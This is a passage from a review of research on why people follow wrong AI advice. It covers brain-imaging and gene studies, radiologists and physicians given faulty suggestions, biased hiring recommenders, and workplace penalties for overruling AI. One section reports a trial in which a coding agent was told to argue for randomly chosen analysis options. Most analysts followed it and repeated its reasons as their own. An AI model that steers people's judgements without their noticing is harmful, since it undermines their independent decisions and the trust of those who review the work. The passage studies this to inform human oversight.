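The other main result is that the signal at the front of the head changed sharply around the time of the response when participants resisted the AI, but stayed flatter when they followed it. Baker and colleagues call the flatter signal "executive collapse" and interpret it as a failure to detect the conflict between the object and the marker. In this interpretation, people saw the object but did not think hard enough about it. Some researchers give a similar explanation for the medical students who checked and still made mistakes.

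That is a reverse inference, and other readings are possible. Someone who had weighed the object and the marker and decided the AI was probably right would have little conflict left to detect. The sharp signal might also be a result of overruling the AI rather than what made overruling possible. The results section gives no significance test for the frontal difference.

Baker and colleagues also had few trials to average. Their accuracy figures imply that the marker was wrong about one time in six, or about 25 times per person in the dark. Dividing these trials by whether the object was a target and whether the person followed the AI would have left about six of each kind per person. De Visser and colleagues, by contrast, averaged about 43 errors per person for each of the reliable algorithms.

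### A gene variant and checking

Some people follow wrong advice much more often than others. Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, looked for a genetic reason but did not measure brain activity. The enzyme in the title converts dopamine into norepinephrine, and brain cells use both chemicals to send signals. The researchers chose 100 people from a pool of 795, half with gene variants associated with low enzyme activity and half with variants associated with high activity. Low activity should leave more dopamine relative to norepinephrine in the front of the brain, which may help working memory.

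Participants had 10 seconds to pick the most dangerous enemy unit on a map and a friendly unit to engage it. Software recommended a pair, and participants could click a button to see the relevant distances. In the main part of the experiment, the software was right 80% of the time.

| | Low enzyme activity | High enzyme activity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without advice | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| Correct when the advice was right | 90.8% | 90.6% |
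| Correct when the advice was wrong | 86.5% | 75.4% |

The high-activity group scored about 7 points lower with wrong advice than when working alone. The low-activity group did no worse, but everyone did the unaided trials first, so practice may have hidden a small loss.

When the advice was wrong, the low-activity group also checked the distances more than twice as often as the other group, but both groups checked equally rarely when it was right. Nobody told participants which recommendations were wrong, so something on the map must have made them suspicious before they clicked. The difference in checking seems to support the explanation that people go wrong because they check less, but it may reflect how readily people notice a recommendation that doesn't fit more than a general habit of checking. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that better working memory leaves people more time or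 mental resources to consider the advice, but they did not test participants' working memory.

They also call their sample fairly small and ask for replication before anyone uses genes to select or train staff. This caution is justified. They cite pooled analyses that found only weak and inconsistent links between COMT, another dopamine-related gene, and abilities such as working memory. Comparing two extreme groups also makes a gene look more important than it would be among ordinary job applicants, most of whom have other combinations of the variants.

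### Trust in a music recommender

Advice can also change a judgement that has no correct answer. Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, told people whether they would like a song and then played 10 seconds of it. The same people had rated the songs about three months earlier, so the researchers knew when a prediction was wrong. Each of the 28 people in the analysis used three recommenders, which were right 80%, 50% and 20% of the time.

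When people were told they would dislike a song they had liked, their ratings fell by 0.78 points on a nine-point scale, and when they were told they would like a song they had disliked, their ratings rose by 0.55 points. Everyone heard the music, so the ratings are unlikely to have changed because people failed to check the prediction for themselves. The result resembles the way pathologists' estimates shift toward an AI's number. It may not apply to decisions with a right answer, because a listener who changes her mind about a song has not made a mistake.

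Participants trusted the 80% recommender most. Theta activity, a slow EEG rhythm, was weaker over the front of the head when they read its predictions than when they read those of either other recommender. Many researchers associate this rhythm with mental control, so the result could mean that people monitor a trusted system less. But theta was strongest with the 50% recommender, whose predictions carried no information, and Cheung and colleagues cite uncertainty as a reason.

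The team also measured people's pupils, which widen with arousal and surprise. According to the paper's text, when the 80% recommender predicted that people would dislike a song, their pupils were wider if they liked it than if they disliked it. The pattern reversed with the 20% recommender, as if people had learned to expect the opposite of its predictions. The figure caption gives both directions the other way round, so the pupil result needs confirmation.

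### Small samples and young volunteers

Small samples make real effects easy to miss and easy to exaggerate. The luggage study had 12 people in each group. With groups that small, a two-tailed test would detect a true difference of half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a medium effect, only about one time in five. The measured difference would have to reach about 0.85 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so every detection would overstate the true effect by at least two-thirds.

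Baker and colleagues produced more than 11.7 million simulated decisions by recombining the recordings of 17 people. They argue that this many decisions gives them high confidence in their results for teams, but the simulation can't show whether another 17 people would behave the same way.

| | People analysed | Could they follow wrong advice? | Did the study compare brain activity when they followed and resisted it? |
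|---|---|---|---|
| Goodyear and colleagues | 24 | Yes | No |
| de Visser and colleagues | 19 | No | No |
| Bertheau and colleagues | 34 | No | No |
| Baker and colleagues | 17 | Yes | Yes |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | 100 | Yes | No brain measurement |
| Cheung and colleagues | 28 | Only about their own taste | No |

The participants were mostly in their late teens or twenties, and they did tasks they had learned that day. A radiologist with twenty years' experience may recognise a tumour almost at once, and her brain's response to it may differ from a volunteer's response to a knife in a cluttered image. She also knows how the AI usually performs and will be held responsible for a missed cancer. The luggage study showed each image for 4 seconds, so participants could not save time by looking less, as a busy worker might.

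None of these studies recorded the brain activity of professionals working with a current AI system. Brief searches of PubMed and a preprint server found no 2026 study that did, though a longer search might. In a widely reported 2025 EEG study from MIT, people wrote essays with and without ChatGPT. They were not judging whether a recommendation was right, so the study does not directly show how people accept advice.

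### Which explanation the measurements favour

The measurements do not clearly favour any of the three explanations. The drone study offers the best evidence that people can see an object properly and still follow wrong advice about it. That would count against a pure failure to look and in favour of changed weighing, but the marker's colour may have produced the signal on which this evidence depends. The weaker frontal signal in the same study could mean that people thought less about the conflict or that the advice had persuaded them. The gene study links resistance to wrong advice with more checking, but it measured checking by counting clicks.

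Researchers have paid the least attention to the idea that people misjudge how informative advice is. De Visser and colleagues found that the brain responds more strongly to errors by a reliable algorithm, so people seem to form expectations about how often a machine is right. None of these studies varied how much the AI's evidence overlapped with the participant's own, so they did not test whether people count the same evidence twice.

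For now, brain measurements add little to what accuracy, response times and records of checking already show. They could show whether the evidence registered in the brain of a person who then answered wrongly, which those records can't. A convincing test would show the same objects with right advice, wrong advice and no advice, keep the advice from changing how the object looks, and collect enough errors to compare with correct answers. If the early brain response to a missed knife were as strong as the response to a knife the person found, making people look again probably wouldn't help much, but if it were weaker, the remedy would be to get them to look.

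## How strong the effect is in experiments on real work

Most participants in the brain studies were young volunteers doing a task they had learned that day. Professionals have judged many similar cases without help, so they might notice a wrong recommendation that a volunteer would accept. Researchers have tested this with radiologists, physicians and statistical analysts, but usually on prepared cases, with no patient or client waiting for the answer. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 medical studies published up to May 2025 and found that only two took place in real clinical settings.

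### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its suggestions were all right for the first 10 training mammograms, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

The readers fell into three groups. The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that publishes the journal.

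| Readers | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Bias score when the suggestion was too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 4.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 2.4 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 1.2 |

The bias score measures how strongly readers followed a suggested category that was higher than the true one. Higher categories generally mean more suspicion of cancer, so a reader who follows such a suggestion may send a healthy woman for more tests. Dratsch told RSNA that he had expected wrong suggestions to influence less experienced readers, but was surprised that they also influenced the most experienced.

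The fall in the inexperienced readers' accuracy, from 79.7% with right suggestions to 19.8% with wrong ones, is one of the largest in this literature. But it doesn't measure the harm done by wrong advice, because, as Diagnostic Imaging points out, the researchers did not compare these results with radiologists reading without AI. If the inexperienced readers would have rated 60% of the images correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. If they would have rated 75% correctly, wrong suggestions lowered it by about 55. For the very experienced readers, the harm could have been up to about 37 points.

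A wrong BI-RADS rating does not necessarily mean a missed cancer. RSNA describes BI-RADS as a way of categorising findings, not a diagnosis, though doctors use the category to decide what to do next.

### What a simulated AI can show

No AI produced the suggestions in this experiment. The researchers chose which ones were wrong, so some of the wrong suggestions may have been for images that a real system would get right. A real system may make most of its errors on faint or unusual findings, which many radiologists would also have misjudged without AI.

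The suggestions were also wrong often, on 30% of the last 40 mammograms. At that rate, the percentages in the table work out to an overall accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced readers and about 71% for the very experienced ones. A reader who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. The inexperienced readers did worse because they rejected about a fifth of the right suggestions and accepted most of the wrong ones.

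If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time and readers reacted to each suggestion as they did in the experiment, overall accuracy would be about 77% for the inexperienced readers and 80% for the very experienced. Each wrong suggestion would still do as much harm, but there would be far fewer of them.

Radiologists would probably react differently to a more accurate system, though. Frequent errors give people reason to be suspicious, and the radiologists in the experiment may have started to doubt the system. With a system that errs once in 20 or 100 images, they could go a long time without seeing an obvious mistake. The experiment may therefore overestimate how many errors a good AI would cause and underestimate how often radiologists would accept each wrong suggestion. The perfect training set could have had the opposite effect, because it gave them more confidence in the system than its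 later suggestions deserved.

### Whether experience protects

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. They also accepted slightly more of its correct suggestions, 82.3% against 79.7%. This points to better sensitivity, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, because simply distrusting the AI should have led them to reject more of its correct suggestions too.

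The measure d′, from signal detection theory, is a rough estimate of how well each group told good suggestions from bad. The table shows only the share of wrong suggestions that each group accepted at most, because a reader who gave a wrong rating may have chosen a third category instead of the suggested one. If readers accepted that many, d′ was about 0 for the inexperienced group, which means they could not tell good suggestions from bad, 0.2 for the moderately experienced and 0.8 for the very experienced. The figure for the very experienced readers comes from only five people and 60 decisions on wrongly labelled images.

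Results from other medical studies are mixed. Jackson and colleagues included only studies with at least 30 decision-makers, so Dratsch's study of 27 radiologists would have been too small. Researchers had studied expertise more often than any other factor.

| What the studies compared | Favours protection or independence among experts | No clear difference | Other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often clinicians agreed with the AI | 5 found that experts agreed less | 5 | None |
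| Trust in the AI or its perceived usefulness | 4 found that experts rated it lower | 1 | None |
| Improvement with the AI | 6 found that non-experts gained more | 9 | 2 found that experts gained more |

These comparisons mostly combine right and wrong advice, so an expert who agrees less often may be rejecting the AI's errors or its correct answers. An expert who gains less may have had less room to improve. Two studies in the review looked specifically at wrong advice and reported that experts were less likely to follow it. Another found the same for more self-confident clinicians. Together with the mammography result, these findings suggest that experience gives some protection against wrong advice, but not that experts are immune.

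Experience could protect a worker from wrong AI advice even if it did not make her more careful. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time on cases with two possible answers, so its advice favours the recommended answer by 4 to 1. A novice has separate evidence that favours the other answer by 2 to 1, while an expert, who has noticed more, has evidence that favours it by 9 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the novice should follow the AI and the expert should overrule it. If the AI is wrong, only the novice makes a mistake, although both used the advice correctly.

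If the AI's accuracy rises to 95%, its advice is 19-to-1 evidence for an answer, and the expert should follow it too. Her experience no longer protects her in this case. So as AI systems improve, experts may accept a larger share of the remaining errors, even as the total number of errors falls.

Experts who use AI every day may also lose some of their skill. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a study of doctors who looked for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Their detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using it routinely. The study compared two periods without randomly assigning anyone to use AI, so a change in patients or working conditions could explain some of the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, they would also be less able to recognise the AI's mistakes.

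### Physicians advised by a language model

A suggested BI-RADS category comes without reasons, but a large language model can give a physician both a diagnosis and the reasons for it. Those reasons may make a wrong diagnosis more persuasive, although the physician can also check them.

In *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, van Zyl (2026) describes a randomized trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias after receiving wrong diagnostic advice from a state-of-the-art language model. Sánchez adds that the physicians had training in AI literacy, so knowing about the technology did not fully protect them. The training may still have reduced their mistakes, but only a comparison with untrained physicians could show that.

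This is closer to current practice than a simulated system that suggests a category, but researchers still don't know how often such errors occur with real patients. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and does not establish how large the harm is or how long it lasts.

Physicians can also get too little from a good model. In another randomized trial that Sánchez describes, physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Those with access to it scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues studied also gave an AI's predictions too little weight.

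It is therefore hard to call professionals simply too trusting or too sceptical. Jackson and colleagues cite cases from actual hospital use in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their first judgement, and patients' outcomes did not change. A clinician who can't tell good advice from bad may reject some useful recommendations and accept some harmful ones.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern across medicine and other fields in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the people or the AI did better alone. This shortfall tended to occur in decision tasks, and when the AI alone did better than the people alone. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few used anything like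 a current language model.

These averages combine cases with right and wrong advice, so they can't show how many correct answers people lose when the advice is wrong.

### When the AI misses a cancer

Omission errors are a particular concern in screening, where a radiologist may pass over a cancer because the AI did not flag it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which the median share of cancers that mammogram readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer.

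Readers were also less likely to fix their eyes on these cancers, and looked at them for less time. This is some of the most direct evidence that workers look less, because it comes from eye movements instead of a log of opened pages. However, an AI may miss a cancer because it is faint, and people also pay less attention to faint cancers. The comparison is fair only if readers saw equally visible cancers with and without the wrong indication. Readers may also look away soon after deciding that a cancer is harmless, so a short look could result from the decision instead of causing it.

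The results were more reassuring in MASAI, a trial in ordinary screening that Sánchez reviews. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and reduced the reading workload by 44%.

AI support does not appear to have made radiologists miss many cancers that they would otherwise have found. Such misses should have led to more interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, but the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. A statistical test confirmed that AI support was not meaningfully worse on this measure. Radiologists with AI support also did not send more healthy women for further tests. In both groups, they correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

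The trial measured only the net effect, so radiologists may still have missed some cancers because the AI did not flag them. Suppose AI support helps radiologists find three extra cancers but leads them to miss one they would have found alone. Screening would find two more cancers overall, but one woman would be worse off. Dratsch's experiment used far more wrong advice than a hospital would tolerate, so it can't show how the benefits and harms balance in practice.

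### Biased recommendations in hiring

When several applicants are qualified, a recruiter may have no single correct choice. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), 528 people recruited online screened résumés with recommendations from simulated AI models, some of which favoured applicants of a particular race. Without AI, participants chose applicants of each race at equal rates. With a biased AI, they chose the applicants it favoured up to 90% of the time, according to *BiasLab* (2026).

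The 90% figure is a maximum, not an average, and the participants were not doing their own jobs. The experiment still shows how advice can do harm without causing an obvious mistake. Suppose a recruiter makes 100 choices between two equally qualified applicants, one from each of two groups. Choosing fairly would give each group about 50 jobs, but if an AI always favors one group and she follows it 90% of the time, that group will get 90 jobs and the other 10. She could defend each hire because the person was qualified, even though her choices as a whole are discriminatory.

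Someone who sees only a few applications has little chance of noticing this. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) had 260 people select applicants online using scores that seemed to come from an algorithm. About 60% of those who saw biased scores did not notice the bias, even when the researchers asked about it. Yet people changed biased scores more often than unbiased ones. They may have seen that a particular applicant deserved a higher score without realising that the low scores followed a pattern.

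Workers may also accept a recommendation because it fits what they already believe. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach cite research by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who found no general tendency to follow an algorithm, but found that participants were more likely to follow it when it gave a negative assessment of someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Here the algorithm may influence the decision less than it appears to, because the person might have leaned that way anyway.

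### Analysts working with an AI agent

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, published on 27 October 2026, reports a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The analysts had experience in causal inference (working out from data what causes what). Claude Code is a current AI agent that does much of the work itself as well as giving advice.

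The analysts had to judge whether a fictional farming cooperative's advisory programme was working and whether to expand it. They made four choices about method, each between two reasonable options, such as whether to estimate the effect for every farm in the cooperative or only for those in the programme. For each choice, the researchers randomly picked an option for the agent to favour, without telling the analysts. They instructed the agent to argue for that option without misrepresenting the data, and to change its position if the evidence went against it.

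The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the figure for each choice.

| Choice | Analysts who took the agent's option |
|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | 92% |
| How to weight the data | 90% |
| Which method of comparison to use | 82% |
| Which farms the estimate should cover | 81% |

About 86% of analysts chose the option the agent favoured. The researchers assigned the agent's preferences at random, so the share should have been about 50% if the agent had no influence. The effect of switching the agent's preference was larger than this gap, at about 72 percentage points, because about 86% of analysts chose the first option when the agent favoured it and only about 14% did when it favoured the second.

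Some analysts had stated a preference before they heard the agent's arguments. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, they changed their minds in 60% of cases when the agent favoured the other option, and in 6% when it agreed with them. Lack of an opinion can't explain the 60%, though some of the preferences may have been weak.

The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended this, compared with 36% when it favoured something else. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* gives one-tailed p values for a broader measure, which counted another option besides expansion. They were 0.037 without adjustment and 0.069 in the main analysis, which adjusted for differences between the analysts. Two-tailed tests would roughly double both values, so the evidence for this effect is weak.

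The analysts had less freedom in the final recommendation, because the task set a threshold of 3% to 4% for judging how much the programme had raised productivity. But their estimate of that increase depended partly on their choices of method, so the agent could affect the recommendation by influencing those choices, even if an analyst applied the threshold correctly.

### When neither option is wrong

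Both options were reasonable, so an analyst who sided with the agent did not accept wrong advice, and the 86% figure is not an error rate. The analyst may have been convinced by a good argument. The trial therefore can't measure overreliance or show that the agent misled anyone in the strict sense. It does show that the agent's preference often decided the matter, which is a problem if an employer believes that the analyst decided independently.

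It also makes sense to defer more when both options are acceptable, because there is little to lose and, if people defer to save effort, little reason to spend time comparing the options. The same analysts might have resisted more strongly if the agent had proposed a clearly invalid method. An employer therefore can't use the 86% figure to estimate how often analysts would accept a wrong recommendation.

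The harm here comes from many people making the same arbitrary choice. Suppose ten teams analyse the same programme, and two reasonable methods give different answers. If the teams choose independently, about five will use each method, and anyone who compares their reports will see that the answer depends on the method. If all ten use an agent that prefers the same method and follow its recommendation 86% of the time, eight or nine will use that method. Their agreement will look like strong evidence, although it mostly reflects the agent's preference.

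The researchers strengthened the agent's preferences to measure their influence. In everyday use, an agent may have a weaker preference, mention both options or ask the user to choose. UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI's position in 86% of cases* also notes that the trial covered only one task.

The agent may have been useful in other ways. Mediafax reports that 11 other analysts chose to work without an agent. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used one. Six of the 11 made serious errors of method, as did three of the 50 who used an agent. But the analysts who worked without one had less experience on average, and the researchers did not randomly assign them to do so, so the agent may not have caused the differences.

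### What the analysts said about their choices

At the end of the trial, 52% of the analysts who answered a questionnaire said the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. Yet the agent had influenced them about as much as those who said it played the leading role, according to Obozrevatel. Analysts who followed the agent closely were also about as confident in their conclusions as the others. Workers' own accounts and their confidence may therefore be poor guides to whether an AI influenced them.

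Most of the analysts (77%) also repeated the agent's reasons in at least one answer, sometimes in nearly the same words, but only 15% said that the reasons came from the AI. They hadn't necessarily forgotten the source. People may reasonably give an argument as their own if they understand it and agree with it, and analysts don't usually cite a software tool for every point it helped them with.

However, the failure to credit the agent matters to a manager who reviews the work. Written reasons are normally some evidence that a person has thought about a decision. If the reasons came from the agent, they show only that the analyst accepted them, and a manager who checks the analyst's report against the agent's output may count the same argument twice.

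These results fit the second explanation, that advice changes how people weigh evidence, since many analysts changed their preference after hearing arguments for the other option. They also fit the third, because an analyst who assumed that the agent had compared the options impartially would have overestimated how much she could learn from its preference. The agent's preference was chosen at random, so it contained no information about which option was better. The analysts had no way to know this, so it would be harsh to call their trust a mistake.

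### Penalties for overruling the AI

A worker may also follow advice she knows is wrong, because overruling it could cost her money. Most laboratory experiments leave this out. Participants usually answer alone, and any bonus depends on whether they are right, whereas an employee must also consider how a manager will react.

TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* reports on a controlled experiment by researchers at the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management and ESMT Berlin. Managers in the experiment paid lower bonuses to decision-makers who used their own judgement instead of following an AI's advice, even though these people had put in more effort and made better decisions. The researchers conclude that fear of such penalties makes employees rely too much on AI.

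A simple model shows how a penalty can change a worker's choice. Suppose there are two possible answers, and a correct decision earns the worker L more than a wrong one. She loses P whenever she overrules the AI, whether or not she is right. If p is her estimate of the chance that the AI is wrong, overruling it pays only when

p > ½ + P / (2L)

If there is no penalty for overruling the AI, a worker should do so whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If a correct decision earns her an extra £100 and overruling the AI costs her £40, she should do so only when she is more than 70% sure it is wrong. At 65%, she will follow advice that she believes is probably mistaken. If the penalty is £100 or more, she will never gain by overruling it.

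A penalty for corrections can also stop a worker from checking at all, just as the extra work of making them can. In the earlier invoice example, checking the 75% accurate AI took the clerk 8 minutes and saved 10 minutes of rework on average, a gain of 2 minutes. The AI was wrong on 25% of the invoices and a check revealed 80% of those errors, so one check in five led to a correction. If the penalty for each correction were worse for the clerk than losing 10 minutes, it would outweigh the average gain of 2 minutes per check, and checking would no longer be worth it. She would stop opening the files because she had learned that her manager dislikes corrections, though an observer might conclude that she is complacent.

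Managers who can't judge a decision directly may penalise people for overruling an AI because they take agreement with it as a sign of careful work, particularly if the AI is usually more accurate than the staff. But this would not explain why managers in the experiment paid less for decisions that turned out better. They may have valued obedience to the AI for its own sake, or blamed people for taking a risk even when the result was good.

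TechRadar does not report how large the penalties were, how many people took part or what kind of AI gave the advice. Employees may also have more to lose than a laboratory bonus, such as a promotion or their job, but their managers know them better. The experiment makes it plausible that penalties cause overreliance at work, but it can't show how much.

In some jobs, workers may instead feel pressure to check the AI. A radiologist, for example, can expect blame for missing a cancer even if the AI missed it too. Dratsch suggested to RSNA that making users feel accountable for their own decisions could reduce automation bias. That may depend on what they have to account for. Radiologists have a reason to look for the AI's errors if their hospital holds them responsible for the accuracy of their readings, but agreeing is safer for them if they have to explain only the cases in which they disagreed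 with the AI.

An employer could test for this pressure by having workers record a private judgement before giving their official decision. If a worker privately rejects wrong advice but officially accepts it, she has neither overlooked the evidence nor misjudged the AI, so changing how her manager rewards her will probably help more than changing the software's interface.

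## Whether people treat machine advice differently from human advice

Managers paid lower bonuses to people who overruled an AI, but they might have done the same to people who overruled a respected colleague. Many of the other experiments also don't show whether human advice would have had the same effect. For example, nobody tested whether a person's answers to the film questions would also have stopped participants from saying "I don't know". If wrong advice from a person misleads people just as often, the cause is how they use advice in general, and changing their beliefs about machines won't help much.

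Some psychologists think people defer to machines because they expect machines to make almost no mistakes. Others think people reject advice from a machine when they would accept the same advice from a person.

### The case that people defer to machines

The perfect automation schema is the expectation that a machine will hardly ever make a mistake. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* presents a questionnaire that splits the schema into high expectations and all-or-none thinking, the belief that a machine either works or doesn't.

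The machine heuristic is a similar rule of thumb, that machines are more secure and trustworthy than people. In *Machine Heuristic* (2019), Sundar and Kim had 160 people make airline reservations. Participants were more willing to give their credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one, but according to Penn State, the kind of agent made no difference to those who did not believe in the heuristic. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (Molina and Sundar, 2022) also describes a negative version, the belief that machines can't make nuanced, subjective judgements.

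Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, tested how people take advice rather than whether they hand over a card number. They gave everyone the same figure and changed only its label. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds and guessed again. Some read that an algorithm had calculated the estimate from earlier participants' guesses, and others read that it was the average of those guesses. The researchers measured how much people relied on the advice, on the same 0-to-1 scale used for the pathologists' estimates.

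| Task | Weight on advice from "an algorithm" | Weight on the same advice from "people" |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predicting a song's chart position | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues call this preference algorithm appreciation. They asked 119 researchers in their field to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers wrongly predicted that people would give human advice more weight.

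Giving a machine more weight than a person is not necessarily overreliance. The correct answer for the photograph was 164 pounds, so people who moved further towards the advice became more accurate. In another experiment, the algorithm combined 314 people's estimates, while the human advice came from one of those people. Participants gave the algorithm a weight of 0.34 and the person 0.24. By the researchers' standard, the best weights were 1 and 0.5, so participants underused both sources, and the algorithm by more.

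### The case that people reject machine advice

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose a human judgement over an algorithm's even when the algorithm is more accurate. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) traced it to seeing the algorithm make mistakes. In the first of their five studies, 361 people predicted how successful MBA students had been compared with their classmates. Before the main task, some watched a statistical model make 15 predictions, some made 15 themselves, some did both and some did neither. The first three groups learned the right answer each time. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their bonus.

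People who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose the model, even if they had seen it outperform them. Seeing their own errors did not make them significantly less likely to choose their own predictions. The same pattern appeared when people chose between the model and another participant.

Their loss of confidence in the model was partly reasonable. In the first study, its predictions were off by an average of 22 percentiles, and always guessing the 50th percentile would have been off by about 25. But the participants' own predictions were off by about 27, so they were wrong to prefer their own. In a different task, predicting how US states ranked for airline passengers, the model made about half as much error as people did, yet people who saw it perform were still less likely to choose it.

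Aversion seems to occur outside the laboratory too. Dietvorst (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. The firms that used them made fewer errors, though they may also have been better run in other ways.

### What separates the two sets of results

Participants in the appreciation experiments had not seen the algorithm fail. Logg and colleagues point out that people in the aversion studies also preferred the model, or had no preference, before they saw its results. The two findings are therefore compatible, and the perfect automation schema could explain both. Someone who expects a nearly faultless machine will rely on it heavily at first and be unusually disappointed by an error.

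People's attachment to their own opinions explains some of the rest. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone the model's record. Eighty-eight percent of people chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over their own estimate. The researchers also tested 70 US national security professionals, who gave little weight to advice from either algorithms or people. With advice from an algorithm, the professionals made less accurate forecasts than lay people, because the lay people listened to it.

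Results also depend on which human the machine is compared with. In the X-ray task described in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, people trusted a human expert most, then an AI, then a human novice. Their trust fell after errors and later recovered, but they forgave the AI as readily as the humans, which conflicts with the explanation based on seeing errors. *Imperfect Automation Schema*, by Rieger, Manzey and colleagues, uses its title as the name for this pattern, in which people trust an AI less than a human expert throughout but don't lose more trust in it when it fails.

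People's attitudes to AI also depend on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Qin, Lu and six colleagues, covers 163 studies. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people preferred AI only when it seemed more capable than a person and the task did not call for personal treatment. They tended to favour it for detecting fraud but not for therapy or job interviews. MIT Sloan notes that coders rated how capable AI seemed in each case, so the ratings may not match what the original participants believed.

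Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results on how consumers respond to AI and found a small average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. They argue that this aversion often results from how researchers study it. Neither meta-analysis settles how people handle wrong advice at work. For example, a radiologist who would prefer a human doctor for her own care may still follow software's advice at work.

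### X-rays with advice from an AI or from people

Response times can show whether people handle machine and human advice differently even when they accept both equally often. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025), members of the public looked at X-rays of arms, legs, hands and feet. Each image had a label above it, such as "AI: Fractured", and participants pressed one of two keys to agree or disagree. Each person judged the same 196 images twice, once with advice supposedly from an AI and once with advice supposedly from people. Participants who took too long saw a message telling them to hurry.

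| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 46 | 46 |
| Supposed human adviser | Majority of other participants | Trained radiologists |
| How often the advice was right | 64% (AI), 67% (human) | 60% |
| Extra time taken with AI advice | 90 ms | 47 ms |
| Difference in agreement | None found | Radiologists slightly favoured on some images |
| Probability that the threshold was higher for AI advice | 82% to 99% | 31% to 83% |

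In the first experiment, participants agreed with 82% of correct advice and 26% of wrong advice, and the adviser's identity made no detectable difference. In the second, it made a clear difference only when the advice correctly said that a bone was unbroken. Participants agreed with that advice 92% of the time when it came from radiologists and 88% when it came from the AI.

People took longer with the AI's advice than with a person's and, in the first experiment, agreed with both equally often. These results count against the idea that people simply defer to machines. If they did, they should have agreed with the AI more often, and probably faster. They might also have needed less evidence to agree with it, or started out more inclined to.

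van Maanen and colleagues fitted an evidence accumulation model and concluded that people set a higher decision threshold for AI advice, whether they went on to accept or reject it. For accepting right advice in the first experiment, the distance to the threshold was 3.90 with the AI and 3.51 with people, while support built up at about 4.01 per second in both cases. The extra distance would take (3.90 − 3.51) / 4.01 = 0.097 seconds to cover, close to the measured delay of 90 ms.

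Neither the accuracy of the advice nor the length of its label explains the delay. Because of a coding error, the AI's advice was wrong 3 percentage points more often than the human advice. Wrong advice slowed people by 125 ms, so this difference would add only about 4 ms on average. The label "AI" is quicker to read than "Other participants", so it would have made responses to AI advice faster.

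The evidence for a higher threshold is much weaker in the second experiment. For one kind of decision, the estimated probability of a higher threshold was only 31%, which points slightly the other way, since 50% would mean no sign of a difference. The best-fitting model also allowed the accumulation rate to depend on the adviser, although the average rates were almost identical. The finding that people were slower with AI advice is therefore better supported than any explanation for it.

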